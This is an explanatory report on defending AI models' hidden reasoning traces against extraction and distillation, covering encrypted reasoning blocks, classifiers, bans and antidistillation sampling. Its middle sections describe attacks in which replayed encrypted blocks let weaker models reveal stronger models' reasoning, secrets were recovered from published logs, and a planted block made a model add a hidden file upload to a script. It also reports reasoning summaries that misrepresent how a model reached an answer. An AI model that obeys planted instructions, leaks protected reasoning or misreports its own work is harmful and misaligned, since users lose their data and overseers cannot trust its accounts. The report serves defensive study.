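METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for which OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning through its API. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Such an arrangement lets outsiders check a provider's claims about its model, but the provider can still stop them from publishing what they find.

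Businesses seem to get access to full reasoning traces only rarely. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the company offered full Claude 4 traces in 2025 only for "rare cases", and AWS's *Extended thinking* referred Amazon's cloud customers to their account teams. McCanna wrote in June 2026 that full traces required an enterprise agreement. The passage on summaries in Anthropic's November 2026 documentation no longer mentions this option and says that no display setting returns the raw reasoning.

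Large customers would be easier to vet than anonymous developers, but they also generate far more traces than an evaluator does. Training s1 took only 1,000 traces, so one careless or dishonest customer could leak a useful training set. A provider could reduce this risk by running the customer's own monitoring rules on the full trace and returning only the warnings. Each warning would still reveal something about the reasoning, so the provider would have to limit how many different rules a customer could try.

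## Binding encrypted reasoning to its conversation, model and account

Customers cannot read a model's hidden reasoning trace, but their software often has to store it. The provider encrypts the trace and sends it with the answer, and the software returns this encrypted reasoning block with the next request. Until the summer of 2026, a customer could also send a block back in a different conversation, from a different account or, in many cases, to a different model. Researchers used this weakness to recover the hidden text.

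### Why the reasoning leaves the provider

Many AI services have a stateless API, meaning the server keeps no record of a conversation between requests. The customer's software sends the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier answers.

Agents depend most on getting their earlier reasoning back. Suppose an agent looking into the double-billing fault reasons for a while and then requests the scheduler's code. The customer's software fetches the file and sends it to the model in a new request. Unless that request also contains the reasoning so far, the model has to work out again why it needed the file and which explanations it had already rejected.

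A provider could keep the trace on its own servers instead. OpenAI offers this option, and the customer's software then sends only an identifier for the previous response. But some businesses have zero-data-retention agreements, which forbid the provider from storing their prompts and responses. For these customers, and for anyone who turns storage off, OpenAI returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) compares the block to an encrypted web cookie, which a site stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit.

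By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while its earlier models ignored it.

### Secrecy, tampering and context

The providers had not described their encryption in detail by July 2026. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded from his own tests that the blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides a text and reveals whether anyone has changed it.

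The provider takes the reasoning trace $m$ and a secret key $K$ and computes

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(n, a, m)$$

Here $c$ is the encrypted trace, and $t$ is a tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The nonce $n$ is a number the provider uses only once, so that identical traces produce different blocks. The associated data $a$ is information that need not be secret, such as the model's name. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag from $n$, $a$ and $c$, and rejects the block if the result differs from $t$.

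The tag prevents tampering. Green got an error whenever he altered the encrypted part of a block. But neither the encryption nor the tag necessarily stops a customer from sending an unaltered block in another conversation, to another model or from another account.

To bind a block to its context, the provider has to include that context in $a$. If the server created a block for account 17 and someone sends it from account 23, the server computes the tag with 23, gets a different result and rejects the block. A provider can bind a block to a model, a conversation or the preceding messages in the same way.

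### Blocks that worked anywhere

Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other conversations and even other accounts, so each company was probably using one key for all its customers. The models also read the transferred reasoning. In one test, a session reasoned about a social security number, and the same number then appeared in a session on another account that had received only the block. However, a model told to withhold something mostly kept withholding it after the transfer. Green reported his findings to both companies. By his account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

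*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a working attack that exploits this weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July 2026, all three accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other conversations and accounts, and usually from other models too. Nearly every Gemini model tested could use the others' reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models could use reasoning from earlier GPT models. The Claude models could use one another's reasoning, except that no other model could read Fable 5's.

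Transferring encrypted reasoning between models did the most damage because a company's models are not equally well protected. The strongest models have extensive training to refuse requests for their reasoning, and cheaper ones often have less. The researchers got less protected models to write out the stronger models' reasoning. A provider that monitored only the stronger model for extraction would have missed this.

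Outsiders can't see the original traces, so Panfilov and colleagues checked the recovered ones by comparing their lengths with the billed token counts. On 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82 to 89 per cent of recovered traces were within 5 per cent of the original length. Matching lengths do not prove that every word is right, but a model that had summarised or invented the reasoning would be very unlikely to come this close so often. The companies' own summaries were only about a fifth as long.

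The researchers estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720. They assumed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, would read 12,000 tokens and write 12,000 for each trace. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, reading would cost $120 and writing $600. A set of 1,000 traces, like the one used to train s1, would cost $72. These figures exclude the cost of producing the traces with the stronger model, which an extractor could avoid by collecting blocks from logs that other people had published.

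The recovered traces also showed that some reasoning summaries are misleading. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8's summary describes an orderly geometric derivation, but in the recovered trace the model recognises the problem and states its answer before doing any calculation. Panfilov and colleagues found many such mismatches. A customer who relies on summaries to check a model's work could mistake a remembered answer for a derived one.

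They also used the traces to look for signs that other developers had already trained on Claude's reasoning. They gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the first 1 per cent of an Opus 4.8 trace and let it continue. On 15 science and mathematics problems, the overlap in wording between Kimi's answers and Claude's rose from 0.16 to 0.31. For Thinking Machines' Inkling, it barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.22. The researchers say this cannot establish distillation. Kimi might have picked up Claude's style from text that other people had published, and the test used Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, the model named in the American agencies' accusation.

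### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can study or continue it. These records can include encrypted blocks, which look like random characters and seem harmless.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and AI models, and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks. They recovered 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions. They also recovered 367 pieces of personal information, though much of it came from benchmark tests and belonged to invented people. Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained anything private, but because a session has many blocks, 4.9 per cent of the sessions did.

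A developer who removes a password from the visible text cannot check whether an encrypted block still contains it. Asking the agent to remove secrets from the record can make things worse, because the model may list them all in its hidden reasoning. Of the 704 sensitive items that the researchers recovered from reasoning in genuine user sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation and 64, about 9 per cent, were exposed only through the blocks. That share would presumably be higher among developers who had carefully cleaned the visible text.

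Blocks could also carry hidden instructions. In a demonstration, a model continuing a session that contained a planted block was asked for something unrelated, a script to edit a presentation. The script it wrote also uploaded the file to an outside server. Nothing in the earlier visible conversation would have warned the user.

The researchers reported the attack to the providers before publishing, and all the providers acknowledged the report. By August 2026 the attack no longer worked. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers had largely fixed the vulnerability by checking blocks more strictly, for example by including information about the conversation in the tag.

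Adding checks to new blocks does not protect old blocks that are already public. A provider can retire the key that encrypted the old blocks, but this makes them unreadable to everyone, including customers who want to resume an old session. The researchers suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that a session was theirs and have its blocks reissued. Users can delete the blocks before sharing a record, and should treat any secret in a record they have already shared as exposed.

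### What each restriction prevents

A provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers or restrict where a block works. The measures protect against different kinds of misuse:

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the server | Collecting reasoning blocks from customers' records | Getting the model to repeat its reasoning |
| Binding to the account | Reading other people's blocks; moving blocks to a new account | Misusing blocks from one's own account |
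| Binding to the model | Getting a less protected model to reveal the reasoning | Getting the original model to reveal it |
| Binding to the preceding messages | Putting a block into an edited or invented conversation | Adding a new message to the real one |

If the provider stores the reasoning on its server, the customer receives a random identifier instead of an encrypted block. The server must still check who is using the identifier, or the identifier would have the same weakness as an unbound block. Storage also costs money, and it cannot replace encrypted blocks for customers with zero data retention, who need them most.

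Binding encrypted reasoning to an account is easy, because the server already knows who is making the request. It would have prevented people from decoding the reasoning in other people's published logs. But it does little against someone copying a model, who can produce the encrypted blocks and send them back from the same account.

Binding encrypted reasoning to a model blocks the method the researchers used, but customers have good reasons to change models. A company may use an expensive model to plan a programming task and a cheaper one to carry it out. If the cheaper model cannot read the earlier reasoning, it can use only the visible messages.

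Binding to all the preceding messages is the strictest of these measures and breaks the most legitimate software. Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser version, in which each block depends only on its account, its conversation and the block before it. The associated data for block $n+1$ would be

$$a_{n+1} = H\big(u \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(r_n \,\|\, q_2) \,\|\, q_1\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $u$ identifies the account, $s$ the conversation, $r_n$ is the reasoning in block $n$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are extra values called salts, and $\|$ means joining the pieces together. By arranging the blocks' hashes in a tree, a provider could still check the order of the remaining blocks after a customer had deleted old parts of the conversation.

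A single block copied from a log would then be useless, but the researchers acknowledge that someone with the entire conversation could replay it in order and pass the check. An extractor who generated the conversation has all of it, so the looser scheme protects published logs better than it prevents distillation.

They also suggest that a server should never accept the same block twice. That rule is hard to apply to a stateless API, where the software resends the whole history with every request. To distinguish a normal continuation from a replay, the server would have to keep some of the records that the stateless design was meant to avoid.

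A provider could instead delete the reasoning after each turn and return no encrypted block, a mode that several providers support. This leaves no block to steal, but the model loses its earlier reasoning, as happened with Claude Code's bug.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks

Anthropic calls its system preserved thinking and describes it as a defence against distillation. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that editing the conversation before an encrypted reasoning block could make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The API now checks that the messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) before each returned block are unchanged. If they have changed, the API rejects the request unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

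Anthropic introduced the check first for new accounts, where it saw the most abuse related to distillation. Binding to the account covers a slightly different set of models:

| Claude models | Message check, accounts opened before 31 August 2026 | Message check, newer accounts | Blocks bound to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
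| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | No |

Exempting older accounts spares established customers a sudden change, but it probably also makes those accounts more valuable to extractors, who already buy accounts in bulk. Anthropic has closed this gap for its strongest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, by applying the check to every account, according to its *Release notes*.

Account binding also makes bans more effective. An extractor that moves its traffic to a new pool of accounts after a ban, as Alibaba did, cannot use the blocks the old pool collected. For several models, the API can ignore blocks from any account that is no longer in good standing. Accounts within the same organisation can still share blocks.

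When a customer switches models, reasoning can mostly move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. A technical page from Anthropic, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that Fable 5 can read Opus 5's reasoning, but Opus 5 cannot read Fable 5's. Older models, including Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, can still read one another's blocks, so any protection for their reasoning has to come from other measures, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect distillation. When a model cannot read a block, the API omits it without returning an error. If the customer later switches back to the original model, that model can use the block again, provided the customer's software has kept it.

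O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API automatically drops all reasoning that follows an edited message. Suppose the developer of the billing program edits the first message to mention the company's second time zone. OpenAI's model continues without the dropped reasoning, while Anthropic's API by default returns an error for models and accounts under the new check. If the developer instead puts the correction in a new message at the end, both APIs can keep the reasoning.

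OpenAI also restricts reasoning to one model family. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can read one another's reasoning but not GPT-5.5's. This is convenient for customers who switch between the large and small versions of a model. The restriction does not separate a well-protected model from a less protected one in the same family, so OpenAI has to rely on its other defences there.

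### What developers have to change

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications do not need to change anything. Companies that have built their own agents may have to rewrite the code that manages the conversation, because a lot of ordinary software edits earlier messages.

The most common reason for changing earlier parts of a conversation is probably compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a short summary so that a long conversation still fits into the model's input. Some software also inserts reminders into earlier messages, or adds and removes tools during a task. Under Anthropic's check, any of these changes can cause an error when the software sends back a later block of encrypted reasoning. Anthropic now offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, both in beta. Developers who use the compaction service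 give up some control over what stays in the model's input, since their own software no longer writes the summary.

Having the API drop the affected blocks avoids the errors, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap and warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, without saying by how much. For a hypothetical agent with ten earlier reasoning traces of 2,500 tokens each, rereading all 25,000 tokens at Haiku 4.5's prices would cost 2.5 cents, while writing them again would cost 12.5 cents and take longer. The model will not necessarily repeat all of its reasoning, but if the software edits the history before each request, the model may have to repeat some of it every time.

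Removing secrets has also become more cumbersome. According to Anthropic, a developer who deletes a password from the history must also delete every reasoning block after the point where it first appeared. This is sensible for privacy because those blocks may well repeat the password, but the agent can lose nearly all its previous reasoning if the password appeared near the start of a long session.

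A conversation can switch models without the developer's involvement. A routing service may pick a cheaper model, or a fallback model may take over when the first one refuses a request. The fallback model cannot read the first model's reasoning, so the quality of the work may drop for no visible reason.

Mistakes in checking blocks can stop honest customers' software from working. In January 2026, months before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, customers who moved conversations between Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms got errors about invalid signatures. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised them not to mix the platforms while the company worked on a fix. Responses from an eight-hour period could still cause errors afterwards. The errors would have affected developers who spread their traffic over several platforms to guard against outages.

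When a conversation's history stays unchanged, the API can more often reuse work it has already done on that text, which makes requests cheaper and faster. The savings may offset part of the cost of rewriting software so that it no longer edits old messages.

### What encryption cannot hide

A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so the server must decrypt the block for the model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". Binding can ensure that the right model reads a block in the right conversation, but it cannot control what the model writes next. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

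An encrypted reasoning block reveals how long the model reasoned, even if nobody decrypts it. Green hid a secret byte in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. The model obeyed, but the length of its reasoning varied with the secret, and over 80 trials he could tell the eight bits apart. Response time alone gave a similar signal, so a user of an ordinary chat window might detect the signal without seeing a block. Better encryption would not help, because the leak comes from the amount of reasoning rather than its text.

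## Screening requests and responses for attempts to extract reasoning

Encryption cannot control what a model writes, so providers also train their models to keep the reasoning trace private and use classifiers to catch attempts to obtain it. These classifiers are programs, often small language models, that read a request or response and estimate whether it is part of an extraction attempt.

### Training, classifiers and bans

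OpenAI combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of campaigns and enforcement against accounts. The training includes adversarial training, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-generated Chinese news brief. In this method, a developer attacks the model as it trains and rewards it for resisting.

The model has to learn to distinguish requests for an explanation from attempts to extract its reasoning trace. A developer whose program billed some people twice may ask why the model ruled out the payment library, and deserves a proper explanation. An extractor wants the trace itself, including the false starts. The model is annoying to work with if it refuses every question about its reasoning, but it may repeat the trace if it answers too freely.

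A classifier on requests can stop an attempt before the model answers, but a single request gives it little evidence of intent. In February Anthropic described a typical extraction request, which asked for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, something many honest analysts also want. The request became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic therefore runs tools that look for patterns across accounts, as well as classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning.

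A classifier on responses can have better evidence than one on requests, because the provider holds the hidden trace and can compare the response with it. If a response repeats long passages of the trace, it hardly matters how innocent the request looked. But extractors can try to get the reasoning in an altered form, which a search for the exact wording would miss. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic's classifier has blocked several such attempts.

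The provider also has to check the arguments an agent sends when it calls a tool, such as a file name and the text to write into the file. People don't normally read these arguments, so a model could put its reasoning there and keep it out of its visible answer. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's output classifiers now scan the arguments before the customer's software receives them. The scan probably causes little noticeable delay, since most software waits for the complete arguments anyway. But the classifiers could make mistakes, because coding agents legitimately write comments and design notes that resemble their reasoning.

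In DeepSeek's method, Claude wrote new reasoning for existing answers. Comparing responses with the hidden trace would not have stopped this, because the new reasoning need not match any hidden trace. A classifier has to recognise the task instead, but teachers and test writers make similar requests.

Flags on single requests can also count against the account that sent them. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. DoNews reports that OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year. Extractors can buy replacement accounts in bulk, so the number of bans mainly indicates how much effort each side is making. The speed of the bans matters more, because it limits how much an extractor can collect from each account.

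### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's extraction classifier works in two stages. The company has published few details of it, but has explained the same kind of design for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content. For these, Anthropic first built a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but needed 50 per cent more computing power. Anthropic then added a less accurate classifier that needs less computing power. It reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the original classifier.

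The cheap classifier can afford many false positives, because a flag from it leads to a closer look and the customer never notices. Suppose it flags a share $f_1$ of honest exchanges and a share $d_1$ of extraction attempts. Of the exchanges it passes on, the accurate classifier flags shares $f_2$ and $d_2$. Then the whole system has

$$\text{false-positive rate} = f_1 f_2, \qquad \text{detection rate} = d_1 d_2$$

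In an invented example, a first classifier that needs little compute flags 5 per cent of honest exchanges, and a second, more accurate one confirms 2 per cent of those flags. The system would then wrongly block 0.1 per cent of honest exchanges, and the second classifier would have to read only about a twentieth of the traffic. If the first flagged 98 per cent of extraction attempts and the second confirmed 92 per cent of those, the system would catch 90 per cent. Any attempt that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the provider has to set the first to flag exchanges even on weak evidence.

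Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction classifier below 0.1 per cent. The classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, among others. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. This is a strong claim, since AI companies put a lot of work into those safeguards, but the comparison does not measure the system's robustness.

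Anthropic can accept more errors in its more general search for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Claude notes whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones.

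A rate of 1 per cent would be ten times too high for Anthropic's extraction classifier. It is more acceptable for self-assessment, which sorts conversations for review after the customer has the answer. Self-assessment therefore comes too late to prevent a leak, but a similar method could help find the accounts responsible. The researchers did not test self-assessment on extraction.

### The campaign against OpenAI in July 2026

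*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives a timeline of the campaign to extract protected reasoning that OpenAI reported on 30 September 2026. OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July. The activity had grown by 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation.

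Encrypted reasoning was not bound to the conversation it came from, and the operators exploited this. OpenAI called the method novel, although Matthew Green had publicly described the weakness in May.

At the peak, the average user sent four matching prompts over two days. No usable volume limit would have stopped that, since an ordinary customer can send four requests in a minute. OpenAI had to recognise the campaign by what the requests asked for and how the accounts resembled each other.

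The numbers also show that an extractor needs little time. If only one in 16 of those prompts had produced a full trace, the operators would have collected 1,000 traces in two days, as many as Google's Gemini supplied for s1. OpenAI's figures count prompts and users, so they cannot be used to tell how many traces the operators recovered.

OpenAI banned the accounts, strengthened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that let customers decrypt reasoning from one conversation in another. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. The fix probably did more lasting good than the bans, since new accounts can replace banned ones.

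OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for this. OpenAI declined to share more when asked, "for security reasons". Anthropic accused Moonshot of a similar attempt in February, which makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, but Anthropic's evidence is not public either.

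### What the companies' results measure

In October Anthropic wrote that "early evidence" suggested a reduction of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact statement from the company, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. The estimate therefore concerns reasoning tokens, and distillers may still collect as many ordinary answers as before. They could train a student model on those answers or use them to reconstruct reasoning traces.

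If extractors had been getting a million traces a month (an invented figure), a 99 per cent reduction would leave them 10,000 and a 90 per cent reduction 100,000. Either number would be enough for many training sets like the one used for s1, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who needs millions of examples across many subjects.

Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. Suppose it used to detect 100 units of extraction and now detects five, while extractors get another 20 by a method it has not discovered. It would report a fall of 95 per cent when the true fall was 75 per cent. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is happening, and Anthropic itself may not know.

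The estimate also covers the combined effect of the classifier, the bans and the binding of encrypted reasoning, which all arrived within a few months. Some extractors may have moved to other companies' models. Anthropic warns of this and argues that one company's defences achieve little if attackers can switch to a less protected model. It also says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new system. The results so far may therefore reflect attackers who had had little time to adapt.

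OpenAI reports results from an internal test rather than an estimate from real traffic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the average success rate of attacks extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, and that the test involved six attack models.

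If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, an extractor needs $1/p$ attempts per trace on average. The last column applies this to a set of 1,000 traces:

| Reasoning sought | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attempts needed for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier prompts | GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | about 1,850 |
| From earlier prompts | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500,000 |
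| From the current request | GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | about 4,400 |
| From the current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | about 111,000 |

An extractor would choose the easier target, so the 0.9 per cent matters more than the 0.2 per cent that most headlines reported. At the ten cents per exchange assumed earlier, 111,000 attempts would cost about $11,000, which an AI company can easily afford. Getting enough accounts would be harder. If OpenAI banned each account after four attempts, the extractor would need almost 28,000 accounts, slightly more than Alibaba used over six weeks. The classifiers and the bans therefore depend on each other. Blocking most attempts forces the extractor to make many more, and each one gives the provider another chance to find the account.

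However, real extractors would not spread their attempts evenly over good and bad methods. If one of 500 attacks always worked and the rest always failed, the average success rate would also be 0.2 per cent, but an extractor who found the working attack would use only that one. The success rate of the best attack that a skilled team could find in weeks of searching would be a better guide to security than the average.

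Binding probably accounts for much of the fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent, since OpenAI's API now drops reasoning from earlier prompts when someone edits the conversation. Binding protects the current request less, because the model is still using its reasoning when it writes the answer. The rate for the current request also fell less, to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier level compared with a 270th, but that fall still suggests that training and classifiers make a real difference apart from binding.

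OpenAI stopped the campaign in July and released GPT-6 Astra in September, yet more than half of the attacks on the model's earlier reasoning still succeeded in the test. Fixing the bug that one group had exploited evidently left other ways to extract reasoning.

### Wrong blocks

A false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent sounds negligible. Its effect depends on how rare extraction is. As an illustration, suppose that a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts, and that its classifier catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of honest requests:

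$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900 \text{ correct blocks}, \qquad 9{,}999{,}000 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ wrong blocks}$$

Only about one blocked request in 12 would be an extraction attempt. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were extraction attempts instead, the same classifier would correctly block 90,000 requests and wrongly block 9,900. A classifier's blocks can therefore go from mostly correct during a large campaign to mostly wrong a week later. Anthropic's published rate is an upper limit, so its true number of wrong blocks may be much lower.

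A provider should not ban an account because of one flag. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4 per cent. But the average account in July's campaign sent four matching prompts, so a rule that required five flags would have missed it. A provider would do better to consider the share of an account's requests that are suspicious, and whether other new accounts behave the same way.

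The classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. A company that tests AI models, or a teacher who collects worked solutions, may send the same kind of request all day. If the classifier misjudges one such request, it will probably misjudge many. The average error rate can therefore be low even when the product hardly works for a small group of customers.

Even a low rate of wrong blocks can also disrupt many agent tasks, because one blocked request can interrupt a long task. If 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 requests has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. The customer then has to find out what went wrong, but a detailed explanation from the provider would also help extractors avoid the next block.

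Customers may also have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The charge is meant to make repeated probing expensive. If blocked attempts are free, an extractor pays only for the ones that work. If every attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each trace costs $c/p$ on average. At ten cents per attempt and a success rate of 1 per cent, that is $10 per trace instead of ten cents. The charge will be less of a deterrent to extractors who use stolen cards or free trial credits.

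Anthropic's condition limits the share of honest requests that the safeguard blocks, but most blocked requests could still come from honest customers. In the illustration with 1,000 extraction attempts, honest customers would pay about 92 per cent of the charges for blocked requests, if all requests cost the same. Most would pay little. A customer who spends $10,000 a month would pay at most about $10 for wrongly blocked requests. Customers may resent being charged for a mistake more than they resent the amount, and Anthropic could avoid the problem by refunding those who show that a block was wrong.

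Screening costs the provider money too. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. 许 reports Anthropic's complaint that the industry's incentives discourage defences, because they are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Giving up this revenue suggests that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, although the company also gains if its rivals' models improve more slowly.

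### Blocking a whole subject

A provider can also refuse certain dangerous tasks to almost everyone, whatever their purpose, as it does with safeguards against helping with biological weapons. These safeguards also limit what can be distilled, though they were not meant to, because a student model cannot learn from answers the teacher model never gives. The provider does not have to identify extractors, link thousands of accounts or hide the reasoning behind an answer.

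Screening is most useful for protecting narrow skills, where the other measures are weakest. A narrow skill may take only a thousand good examples to teach. Volume limits cannot stop a developer from collecting that many, and even a 99 per cent reduction in extraction might leave enough. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models while it was developing GLM-5.3. A model that declines to write attacks on software gives such a developer less to collect.

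There is little evidence that screening works against extractors. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly foiled one attempt, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. All its other misuse cases involved the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Extractors may have avoided the strongest models because of their safeguards, but the models' price or newness could also explain this.

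Blocking a subject also affects every honest customer who works in it. Someone who defends a company's network needs to know how an attack works, and may need a working example to test a repair. The provider can make exceptions for verified professionals, but this gives extractors a reason to pose as professionals, as they already did with Anthropic's programme for security researchers. Blocking cannot protect the abilities that extractors have sought most, such as ordinary programming and tool use, because customers are paying for those. Some of that general skill carries over to the blocked subject, since a model that has learned to find and repair software faults has learned part of what it needs to exploit them.

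## Rewording outputs so that they teach a copy less

A provider can also give every customer a full response but word it so that a student model learns less from it. This is possible because a model can usually answer a question in many acceptable ways. Suppose a developer asks why a program bills some people twice, and the cause is how it handles time zones. The developer may be equally happy with an explanation that starts with the time zones or one that starts with the duplicate bills. If a student model would learn less from one of these, the provider loses little by choosing it.

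Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, turn this idea into a formula. Let $p_T(y)$ be the probability that the teacher would normally produce the output $y$, and let $V(y)$ measure how much training on $y$ would help a student. The provider should then release outputs with the probability

$$p(y) \propto p_T(y)\, e^{-\lambda V(y)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At zero the teacher behaves as usual, and at higher values it increasingly avoids outputs that would help a student. For a given amount of change to the teacher's behaviour, this rule reduces the average value of the outputs to a student as much as possible.

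Estimating $V$ is difficult because, as in prediction poisoning, the provider cannot see the extractor's student. Most methods therefore use a small stand-in model, here called the proxy student.

All the student scores in this section come from tests with passive attackers. Attackers who clean the data first, or who continue training the student with reinforcement learning as Javaheri and colleagues did, can recover much of the lost accuracy.

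### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes. The provider first picks a skill to protect, such as school mathematics, and measures the proxy student's loss $\ell$ on a set of examples. The loss falls as the proxy gets better at that skill.

Now suppose that the proxy trained for one small step on a possible next token $v$. If its loss on the task would rise, the token is bad training material, which is what the provider wants. The token's score is this change in the loss:

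$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters, $p_\theta(v)$ for the probability it gives the token, and $\eta$ for the size of the training step.

Computing this directly would take a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small step, the score is proportional to

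$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v) \big\rangle$$

This product of two gradients tells how fast the task loss rises when the proxy learns the token. It also tells how fast the token's probability rises when the proxy gets worse at the task, and that is much easier to measure. The provider computes the gradient $g = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$ once. It then makes a second copy of the proxy, with the parameters moved slightly in the direction of $g$, so that the copy is a little worse at the task. Comparing the two copies gives an approximate score for every token at once:

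$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(v) - \log p_\theta(v)}{\epsilon}$$

The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001. A token scores highly if the worse copy is more likely to write it. The teacher then picks its next token with the probability

$$p(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v) + \lambda \hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, the usual setting for how random a model's choices are, and $\lambda$ is again the strength. This example uses invented numbers and a temperature of 1:

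| Next word | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\hat\Delta$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | 0.600 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| "So" | 0.399 | +0.5 | 0.56 |
| "volcano" | 0.001 | +5 | 0.13 |

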